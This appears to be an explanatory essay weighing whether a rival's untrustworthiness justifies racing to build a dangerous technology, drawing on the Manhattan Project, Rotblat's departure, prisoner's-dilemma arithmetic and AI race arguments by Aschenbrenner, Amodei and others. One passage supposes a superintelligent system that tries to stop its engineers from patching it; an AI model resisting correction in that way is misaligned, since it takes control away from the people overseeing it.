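# Should a rival's trustworthiness decide whether a dangerous technology is restricted? The atomic bomb, the dictator and AI

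## What does the atomic-bomb thought experiment ask?

The atomic-bomb thought experiment is set in 1940. A bomb of enormous power looks feasible to physicists, and a dictator whom nobody trusts may already be building one. Should a democracy build it first? If someone proposes that *nobody* build it, is the dictator's character a good reason to refuse?

Some people think the case is about who ends up with the bomb. They would worry about a democracy having it, but much more about the dictator having it, so they conclude that a dangerous technology should go to whichever side the world can trust with it. Others think the dictator is mostly irrelevant. In their view, states should decide whether to restrict a technology based on how dangerous it is and whether each state can check what the others are doing. If a ban passes those tests, they think it is as worthwhile with a dictator as with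 a friendly government.

Artificial intelligence has revived the argument, usually with China's government as the dictator. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to dozens of things, and that the comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended that the United States race to advanced AI with a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. In 2025, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the analogy is misleading in some ways. For instance, AI companies release powerful models that malicious users can misuse, whereas no government has ever released a warhead to the general public.

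### Where the example comes from

The example seems to have no single author, but several writers have published similar ones. The closest comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In *Hiroshima Day*, published in The Nation, he recalls a social studies class in the autumn of 1944, when he was 13 and had never heard of the Manhattan Project. His teacher asked the pupils to suppose that some nation had made a bomb from uranium-235, a thousand times stronger than the largest bombs then in use, and to write a short essay on whether this would be good or bad for the world. As far as Ellsberg remembers, everyone answered that it would be bad. The pupils thought Germany would probably get the bomb first, but they would have said the same of a bomb held by a democracy.

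That fits the second reading well, but it is one man's recollection of a school exercise, written down decades later. The teacher had also asked an easier question. A person can be sure that the world would be better off without the bomb and still have no idea what to do about a dictator who may be making one.

Another related work, *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, tells the story of the bomb but reads like a story about AI until the last paragraph. It includes the repressive rival but is set just after 1945, when one country already had the weapon. Its characters consider options including an ultimatum (open your laboratories to inspection or be destroyed), treaties, a United Nations agency, and giving up the technology to lead by moral authority. The essay *narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* explicitly compares the scientists' wartime case for building the bomb before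 Hitler did with an argument about AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) before China does.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) gives a few reasons to study the atomic bomb rather than some other invention. The main players knew from the start how much it would matter, and historians have studied their choices in great detail. All five major powers of the Second World War also tried to build one, which makes the episode close to a natural experiment.

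### Four versions of the case

The example as usually told doesn't say what the democracy could do instead of building the bomb, and the answer depends almost entirely on that. The split below is only for clarity and isn't standard.

| Version | What the democracy can choose | The usual first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on offer | Build, or stand aside while the dictator perhaps builds | Build |
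| 2. A ban that can be checked | Build, or join a ban under which inspectors would catch a cheat | Join the ban |
| 3. A ban that cannot be checked | Build, or sign and hope | Build, or sign and keep a program in reserve |
| 4. A weapon that may destroy everyone, whoever builds it | Any of the above, with a different weapon | Nobody should build |

If a ban isn't possible, the dictator's character matters a great deal. If the democracy doesn't build the bomb, he will probably be the only one who has it, and how bad that would be depends on what he'd do with it. Most people who say "build" are picturing this version. But even in this case "build" is an incomplete answer, because building first only gains time. The essay *winning arms races* raises this problem with AI developers, asking what exactly the winner will do with the lead and why they expect governments to carry out that plan rather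 than some easier stopgap.

Now put a checkable ban on the table. The democracy gives up its own bomb, and in exchange the dictator goes without his. His cruelty has stopped being a reason to refuse; if anything it's a reason to accept, since his is the bomb that everyone fears most. A sceptic can still object, but the objection has to change. The worry becomes breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and rushing to the forbidden weapon before others can respond. How quickly the dictator could do that is a question about his factories and his uranium, and about how soon inspectors would notice, more than about his morals. (There's also a blunter ground for refusing: the democracy may expect to win the race and prefer being the only one armed. That is at least a coherent position, but it's a case for monopoly, and it would apply against a perfectly pleasant rival too.)

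If nobody can check the ban, the dictator's character matters again, but only a narrow part of it. The democracy needs to know whether he keeps agreements when he could break them unseen. It also needs to know whether he believes the democracy will keep them. Tellings of the story tend to leave out this second question, even though a frightened democracy might well run a secret program of its own.

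The fourth version changes the weapon, while the other three change the treaty, so it can be combined with any of them. Its best-known illustration is in *Should AI Be Open?* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), which imagines a group of high-minded people in 1920 who fear atomic despotism. To stop any one country from monopolising the bomb, they invent a type that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they post the instructions to every household in the world. But a bomb assembled slightly wrong blows up the whole hemisphere. Within a week both hemispheres are destroyed, and it doesn't help that the first person to build a bomb was decent.

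Alexander was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. No one has built such a system. It belongs in the fourth version because of the fear that developers could lose control of it, so that it acts against their wishes in ways they cannot stop. Alexander gives the example of map software that occasionally directs a driver off a cliff. Google's engineers can patch the map, but a system cleverer than its engineers might try to prevent the patch. People dispute how likely that is, and the fourth version is only about what would follow if the danger were real.

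Comparing the versions also shows that the two readings can be compatible. For a technology that really is decisive, *Most Technologies Aren't Races* ranks cooperation by everyone first and having the "good guys" ahead second. Someone with that ranking would take the checkable ban when it's available and try to build first only when it isn't. The disagreement is then about which version matches the real world.

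### Three kinds of trust

"We can't trust them" is the commonest thing said against agreements with dictators, and it can mean at least three things.

*Trust to keep an agreement* is confidence that the rival will do what it has agreed to do. A government may jail its critics and rig its elections, yet still be reliable about a border treaty. It might have honoured every line for thirty years because the treaty suits it and its neighbours would notice a breach.

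*Trust with the technology* is confidence that the rival would not use the finished technology to dominate or harm others. The same brutal government probably does not deserve this kind of trust. If it had the only bomb in the world, most of its neighbours would be afraid, even though it had kept to the border treaty.

*Trust to build safely* is confidence that the rival would avoid accidents and loss of control while developing the technology. Even a decent government may not deserve this trust. For example, a democracy with free courts and no plans to attack anyone might let its laboratories skip half their safety tests because a minister wants results before an election.

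Alexander's 2015 essay distinguishes bad aims from carelessness. It responds to an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked the founders of OpenAI, then a new organisation planning to share its AI freely, whether they might empower a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman answered that having many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought they should worry about careless developers instead. He proposed a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who has no evil aims but wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. If the AI gets out of control, nobody will be able to use it, for evil or anything else.

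Ellsberg makes a similar point from his own life. In 1946 his father, whom he loved, kept driving while exhausted, fell asleep at the wheel and hit a roadside wall. The crash killed Ellsberg's mother and sister. He came to connect it with President Truman and the bomb, and concluded that an admirable, well-meaning authority can still fail to pay attention to danger.

Each version of the thought experiment depends on a different kind of trust. If no ban is available, the democracy worries first about what the dictator would do with the technology. If a ban is available but can't be checked, it worries about whether he keeps agreements. If the weapon may destroy everyone, it worries about whether anybody, including the democracy itself, can build it safely. It is a mistake to use evidence about one kind of trust to settle another. For example, a regime's crimes against its own people may be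 real but still be weak evidence that it would cheat on a treaty.

Someone can deeply distrust a government and still want a pact with it. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes China's leader as a Marxist-Leninist who hopes to outdo Mao as a dictator, but he also calls for the sort of arms control that steadied the Cold War.

### Restricting one side or both

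Restriction is unilateral when one side limits itself whatever the other does, and mutual when each side limits itself on condition that the other does too. In the 1940 case, if a democracy shuts its uranium laboratories unilaterally, the dictator can keep his open. A treaty would require both to shut theirs.

Arguments about AI often miss the plain difference between a unilateral pause and a mutual one. In Alexander's comic 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a Supporter suggests that America negotiate a pause in AI development with China, one that both countries could monitor and enforce. An Opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. The Supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, but the Opponent keeps repeating his objection until somebody cuts his microphone.

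In between, the Supporter tries to guess the real objection. He admits that China might not agree to a pause, but says informal talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well and the country that is behind has more to gain from a halt. To guard against China signing and then cheating, he suggests that each country monitor the other's data centres, the big computing sites where companies train and run AI. He thinks this would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring. For someone afraid of losing AI's benefits, he proposes red lines that would trigger the pause and green lines that would end it. He adds that people could keep their chatbots, because the pause would cover training new systems, not running existing ones.

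He also cites specific advocates of pausing AI. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most famous advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

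Alexander wrote both parts and gave the Opponent nothing sensible to say, so the dialogue is poor evidence of how often the mistake occurs. Others have noticed it too, though. The newsletter issue *AI #161 Part 2* complains that the same argument recurs whenever anyone says "pause", whether or not the speaker would support one. An NDTV opinion column, *Trump, Suprisingly, Is Right This Time About Both China And AI*, objects to press coverage that offers only full speed or a Chinese victory, when both countries could slow down instead.

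The confusion comes partly from the word "pause", which describes what one's own country would do and leaves out the condition that the rival pause too. But there is also a better reason for it, which the Opponent never states. A mutual restriction that nobody can check becomes unilateral once the rival starts cheating. So "we can't pause alone" may mean "I don't believe they'd really stop", and that deserves an answer about inspection. It's also fair to ask advocates what they would do if China turned the offer down. Anyone who would still pause does favour unilateral restriction.

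### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory of why two rivals might both build a weapon that both would prefer nobody had. In the original story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. The table below applies the model to the bomb. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now, with 4 the best result for a player and 1 the worst. The democracy's score comes first in each cell.

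| | Dictator refrains | Dictator builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Democracy builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the dictator refrains, the democracy earns 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If he builds, it earns 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for the democracy either way. The dictator faces the same payoffs, so both build and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had refrained.

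In a single round of this game, trust alone isn't enough to stop either side from building. Even if the democracy were certain that the dictator would refrain, it would still score higher by building, 4 against 3. Good character alone isn't enough either if the scores stay the same, because two blameless democracies would also both build. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies the game to the United States and China and draws the usual moral, which isn't quite what the table shows, that cooperation would be better for both if they could trust each other, and since they can't, racing may be the rational choice.

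The outcome can change if cheating has consequences for the cheater. Kluth notes that players who meet round after round can settle into something stable, as the superpowers did under deterrence. Verification, which lets each party check that the other is complying, can also create such consequences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other.

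Suppose both sides sign a ban, and inspectors catch a secret program in time with probability *q*. If they catch it, the other side builds too, and both score 2. If they miss it, the cheat scores 4 and the victim scores 1. Against a rival who complies, cheating scores 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) on average, or 4 − 2*q*, while complying scores 3. So cheating scores less than complying when *q* is above one half.

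That reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because a side that complies while its rival cheats still does slightly worse than if it had built as well. If *p* is the chance that the rival will comply, signing and complying is the better bet whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. With inspectors who catch four cheats in five, the democracy need only think it more than 25% likely that the dictator will keep his word. If they catch nine in ten, the threshold falls to about 11%. The game is now what theorists call a stag hunt, which Kluth would like to see the two powers play. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and each cooperates as long as he's confident enough that the other won't leave to chase a rabbit.

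The result depends on how valuable it is to be the only one with the weapon. If that is worth 10 instead of 4, because the owner could dictate terms to the whole world, then cheating on a rival who complies is the better choice unless inspectors catch more than seven in eight programs. A higher value requires better inspection, whether the party tempted to cheat is a dictator or an elected president.

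## Did fear of Hitler's bomb justify building one?

The first version of the thought experiment, in which no ban is available, is close to what happened. From 1939, physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany might be making an atomic bomb, and they urged their own governments to build one first. Germany never came close to having one. By the time the American bomb was ready, Germany had surrendered, and the United States used it on Japan.

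### The warnings of 1939 and 1940

In August 1939, a month before the war, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, probably wrote it, according to the notes in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). Einstein still took responsibility for it and later called it the greatest mistake of his life.

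*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) is more cautious than its reputation. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain soon, and that a very powerful bomb was conceivable but much less certain. He pictured a boat carrying the bomb into a port, since it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for university experiments, but he didn't ask for a bomb project.

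Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mentions Germany only at the end, where it gives two signs that the country might be pursuing a bomb. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. This is weak evidence, since a government that had only read the published physics might keep its ore just in case, which is roughly what Einstein was advising Roosevelt to do.

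Seven months later, two physicists at Birmingham who had fled the Nazis made a far more definite proposal. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) explained that a bomb would need uranium-235, the light form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. A lump above a critical size would explode, but anything smaller was safe, so the makers could keep two smaller pieces a few inches apart and bring them together quickly to set off the bomb. They estimated the critical size at about a pound and the blast as equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, probably enough to destroy the centre of a big city.

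They said they weren't competent to give strategic advice, but they offered some. The bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of it. But if Germany did have the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months at the very least, so if Britain waited for proof of a German bomb, it would start too late. They concluded that Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack anyone.

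This argument requires only that a German bomb was possible. Frisch and Peierls thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had seen the point of separating uranium, and they wanted strict secrecy in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea. That secrecy would also have hindered a ban, because proposing one to Berlin would have revealed that the bomb looked feasible.

The estimate of one pound was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 has to weigh about 52 kilograms to explode, and the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Frisch and Peierls had warned that the critical size was their one real uncertainty. But their low figure made a British bomb look affordable. It also made a hidden German bomb look plausible, because they supposed a separation plant could be too small to attract attention.

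Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* says that Peierls typed the memorandum himself because the two men didn't want to trust a secretary. Officials took the memorandum seriously. A British committee on atomic energy was about to disband when it arrived, but instead continued as the MAUD Committee. In August 1940 the government's scientific envoy, Henry Tizard, went to the United States to tell the Americans they should look into atomic weapons.

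Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had reached the same conclusion independently. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, because he believed scientists shouldn't work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. That August he went home and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein said that he would never do such work himself but wouldn't advise Rotblat either way, as Rotblat recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat decided to work on the bomb, telling himself that the Allies needed one so that Hitler wouldn't dare to use his.

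### How far Germany got

The fear was reasonable at first. German scientists had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, had stayed in Germany. Many people thought the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. There were some physical signs too. After the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet.

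But the physicists reasoned mostly from their own progress. In Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, Rotblat says that once their calculations showed a bomb to be feasible, it was natural to assume that the Germans had found this too. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence about Germany. He also wanted his own program to go faster, and the German threat was his best argument for speeding it up.

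Compton was right about what the Germans knew. By 1942 the German army's weapons office had estimated the critical size at between 10 and 100 kilograms, which was much better than the estimate in the Birmingham memorandum. But German officials decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to build one in time either. They kept a modest research program, mainly on reactors. They never built a large plant for separating uranium, and none of their reactors ever sustained a chain reaction. That same year, the Americans moved from research to production on the basis of much the same physics.

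Rotblat blamed the German failure on bad calculations and faulty experiments. The Germans certainly made some of these errors, but the people who decided not to press on had a fair idea of the cost, and their choice was arguably sensible. Their decision shows that a rival's abilities can be a poor guide to his plans. The Allies had judged Germany's abilities about right, but they wrongly assumed it would press on with a bomb.

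By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic program was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow for a man running a vast secret project, and there was no sign of the industry that a bomb would require. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but said he couldn't treat that as final until someone had explained away every report pointing the other way. Preston (2017), a student paper at Columbia University, stresses how fragmentary each intelligence source was, and the absence of evidence could just have meant that the spies were looking in the wrong place. Still, by June 1944 the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense.

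Groves had set up the Alsos mission to settle the matter. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories. In November 1944 they reached the university at Strasbourg, where the Germans had posted several nuclear scientists. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, went through those scientists' papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

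The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a passage in which Goudsmit, years later, called the Strasbourg papers irrefutable and pointed out that he had found them eight months before the first American test. He was less sure at the time, and both he and Groves wanted more evidence. They got it in the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the rest of the German scientists and their equipment.

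### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at the start of 1944. When he saw how much the Americans were spending and how far they still had to go, he doubted that Germany could do the same while losing a war. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he unhappily kept working.

That March, Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat was shocked at the betrayal of an ally. The story relies on his memory of a conversation 40 years earlier, and he admits that he may not have the exact words. In the 1989 interview, he remembered a weaker remark, that subduing the Soviets was one purpose of the project.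 Around the time of the dinner, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was warning Rotblat about a nuclear arms race between East and West after the war.

In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that according to intelligence the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him in 1989, questioned the date because it was a month before the find at Strasbourg. Rotblat was certain of the date, and it fits with what British intelligence had concluded a year earlier.

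The security officers at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that its dates were impossible, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He was in fact worried about her, so his motives may have been more mixed than the legend suggests. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

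Because Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet, his example couldn't persuade anybody at the time. He explained himself in public only decades later. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes his time on the project as traumatic, and he wrote it only after an editor pressed him to.

Rotblat also asks why so few other scientists left the project, when many had joined because of Germany. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and they would think about how to use the bomb after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral worries and were content to let other people decide.

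Rotblat was hardly a neutral judge of colleagues who had made the opposite choice, and he was relying on conversations, some of them much later. But none of these reasons has anything to do with Germany. Chadwick's reasons weren't about Germany either, or not only about Germany. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes an interview in which Chadwick said he had realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, because some country would sooner or later act on the same ideas. He started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them every night 28 years later. Hitler's defeat gave no reason to stop to someone who believed a bomb was inevitable.

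### From a deterrent to Hiroshima

The bomb's purpose shifted gradually, starting well before Germany lost. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind as the target. Rotblat remembered that as news spread of how Japan treated its prisoners, some colleagues went from thinking the bomb was needed as a deterrent to thinking it was needed to finish the war.

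Rotblat gives one other example of what war did to people's judgement, in a passage that Miller (2005) quotes. He describes a letter of May 1943 from Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to the physicist Enrico Fermi about poisoning food with radioactive strontium. The official American history of the project lists this as something the Germans might do, but Oppenheimer was discussing whether the Americans could do it. He advised against trying unless they could kill half a million men. They never did it, and Rotblat presumed that the technical problems had put them off.

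After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work at Los Alamos continued as fast as before. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) largely blames inertia, since scientists who had come so far wanted to see the project completed. The strongest objections came from Chicago, where a committee led by the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a leading member, sent Stimson a report in June. The Franck Report urged the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy, which became official policy for a while after the war. Szilard followed the report with a petition. Neither changed the decision, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

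Szilard helped to start the project in 1939 because he was afraid of a German bomb. By 1945 Germany had not built one, and he tried to prevent the use of the American bomb. His own aims could have stayed much the same while the project's aims changed.

An opinion essay in Common Dreams cites the Manhattan Project to AI developers as proof that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. The bomb's history only partly supports this. In 1940 a few pages from two physicists were enough to revive a committee, but the British government already feared Germany and had good reason to want what they were offering. In 1945 the US government went ahead even though a committee of physicists had asked it to hold back.

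### By what people knew in 1940

Nobody in 1940 could have known how the German program would turn out, so it's fairest to begin with what people knew then. Given what they knew, the case for starting work on a bomb was strong.

Even a small chance of a German bomb could have justified building one. Let *p* be the chance that Germany would get the bomb if the Allies did nothing, *L* how much worse a German monopoly would be than both sides having the bomb, and *c* the harm done by building a bomb that turns out to be unnecessary. Building is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a German monopoly would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary bomb, the Allies should build whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The 20 is invented, but in 1940 hardly any physicist who had seen the calculations would have put the chance of a German bomb as low as 5%.

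This is the insurance argument. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and a house that never burns isn't evidence that insuring it was foolish. The early stages of the bomb project were also cheap and easy to abandon. Frisch and Peierls wanted to separate a small amount of uranium first, to determine the critical size and find out whether the rest of the work was worth attempting.

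Rotblat became one of the sharper critics of his own reasoning. A Physics World review of a book about him quotes his remark that deterrence "would not have worked with a psychopath like Hitler". He thought Hitler's last order from the bunker would probably have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany. If the counter-threat had only an even chance of restraining Hitler, the threshold for building the bomb would rise from about 5% to about 9%.

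That is still low. The bunker is also the hardest case for deterrence, because Hitler was about to die in a ruined capital and had little left to lose. In 1942 he still had cities to protect and thought he might win the war.

The insurance argument is weakest in its value for *c*. Frisch and Peierls could treat an unnecessary bomb as a modest waste of money and effort because they assumed that Britain might never use it to attack. Someone who also counts two destroyed cities and a nuclear arms race will want a much larger number, even leaving out the fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. If an unnecessary bomb is half as bad as a Nazi monopoly, the Allies should build only when *p* is above one third. The arms race was foreseeable, since Bohr was talking about it at Los Alamos in 1944. But in 1940, with France about to fall and no good information from Germany, a reasonable person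 might have put *p* above even one third.

### By what people knew in 1945

By early 1945, five years later, *p* was close to zero, and anyone who had joined the project only because of Hitler had lost their reason for working on it. When *p* is zero, the formula never favours building a bomb, however terrible a Nazi monopoly would have been.

Criticizing the Allies for misjudging Germany's progress is partly unfair, because up to 1942 the two sides were in similar positions and it would have been reckless to assume that Germany would drop out. The more serious criticism is that in 1943 and 1944, as the evidence improved, the people in charge had little interest in acting on it. Groves wanted every doubt removed before he would discount a German bomb. No evidence could have met that standard while Germany was still fighting, so in practice the fear of Hitler could justify the project until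 the war in Europe ended, by which time the bomb was almost finished.

His defenders reply that the Strasbourg papers came from one university, and that a mistake about them might have led to London's destruction. They add that by late 1944 the United States was also in a brutal war with Japan that had no obvious end, and it would have been strange to discard a nearly finished weapon that might shorten it. The argument about Japan could be a good one. People still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the bombings. But it is a different argument from the one that persuaded Einstein and Rotblat, and Hitler's wickedness doesn't strengthen it.

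The outcome also bears on who can be trusted with the technology. In 1940 two physicists doubted that a decent country could properly use the bomb, because of the civilians it would kill. Within a few years the democracies had the only atomic bombs, and the United States dropped two on cities. Hitler would very likely have done worse. But the plan to build a bomb purely as a threat depended on the Allies' restraint, which didn't last until the end of the war.

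### What the case can show

Tallarita searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons people gave for building something so dangerous, and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. Two of the reasons are that nobody can hold back discoveries and that the enemy will build the bomb. He also lists the prestige that nuclear weapons bring to a country and an inability to believe that the catastrophe will really happen, which he admits to sharing about AI. He thinks it extremely likely that people will build superintelligence if it's feasible.

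Only one of those reasons depends on an enemy. The others would remain if the enemy dropped out, which is more or less what happened at Los Alamos. So when an AI developer cites China as the reason for going fast, it's worth asking what news about China would make them slow down. Rotblat could have answered that question about Germany, and he left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

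The parallel between the bomb and AI has limits. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that no war with millions of deaths is forcing AI's inventors to race, and that private companies started the AI race, whereas a government ran the bomb project. The insurance argument relied heavily on the wartime emergency, so anyone who applies it to AI needs to show that they face a danger of similar size.

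More importantly, nobody in 1940 was turning down a ban. Britain was at war with Germany, neither government would have let the other's inspectors in, and the British were trying to keep even the idea of the bomb secret. The decision to build under those conditions is weak evidence about what to do when a rival offers a ban that both sides can check. If anything, the Birmingham memorandum supports accepting such a ban. It proposed a British bomb to deter Germany from using one, and if a ban had worked, Germany would have had no bomb to use.

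We also can't tell from the history whether such a ban could have worked. Building a bomb turned out to require factories far too big to hide easily, and Goudsmit's team learned more from one set of papers in Strasbourg than the Allies had from years of spying. But Goudsmit got to those papers because an army had taken the city. Hitler never had to decide whether to let inspectors in, and nobody knows what he would have said.

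## What is the case for letting the trusted side build first?

The argument is that somebody will build the dangerous technology, so the side that will use it well should build it first. The physicists of 1940 hoped only that a British bomb would counter a German one. People who make the argument about AI usually want their own side to get ahead and stay ahead.

Set out in full, it has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

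1. *Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.* The evidence has to show that the rival would carry on if we stopped, and also that no workable ban could stop us both.
2. *Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.* The technology has to change what one country can do to another, and the runner-up must be unable to copy it soon.
3. *The rival would use that advantage worse than we would.* This takes evidence about both sides, and about how each would behave with more power than it has ever had.
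4. *We can win by trying.* It isn't enough to show that we're ahead. The extra effort has to change who wins.
5. *Winning is safe enough.* The winner must still be able to control what it has built, even after hurrying.

Someone who accepts all five premises has a good reason to want their side to build first. But someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% sure of all five. That can still be enough to act on if the stakes are high and acting has few downsides, as in the insurance argument about Hitler's bomb.

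The rival's wickedness bears directly on only one premise, that he would use the technology worse. Even proving beyond doubt that a government is brutal would not show that being first would be decisive, or that anyone can build the technology safely.

### How people make the argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner made what is probably the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He forecast AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the series, he calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon humans will ever have developed and says that perhaps only nuclear weapons can match the military advantage it would give. He warns that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the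 world and to control everyone at home. He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends, and relies on its record, including the deaths under Mao, the detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes AI safer. In a close race, both sides would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, each afraid that the other would get there first. A country that is well ahead has time to stop and test. So a comfortable American lead is part of his case that winning would be safe.

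Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more diplomatic version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even the worst adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Rivals could therefore join under this plan, but on terms the coalition had set.

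Anthropic has since made this company policy. Testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its May 2026 policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying AI.

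Then in September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down, though he didn't call for anyone to stop training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI has started to speed up the building of better AI and that safety work needs time to keep pace. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can.

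In the same essay, Amodei warns strongly that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because otherwise projects linked to the CCP will pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, he has two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He thinks the Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore distrusts China both to build the technology safely and to have it once it is built.

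President Trump has made a shorter version of this argument. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said that winning would help to deal with AI's risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't name. By the Monday he was saying that AI's only necessary guardrail was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat safety as a separate problem that a lead gives America time to work on, whereas Trump seems to think it comes with winning and hasn't explained how.

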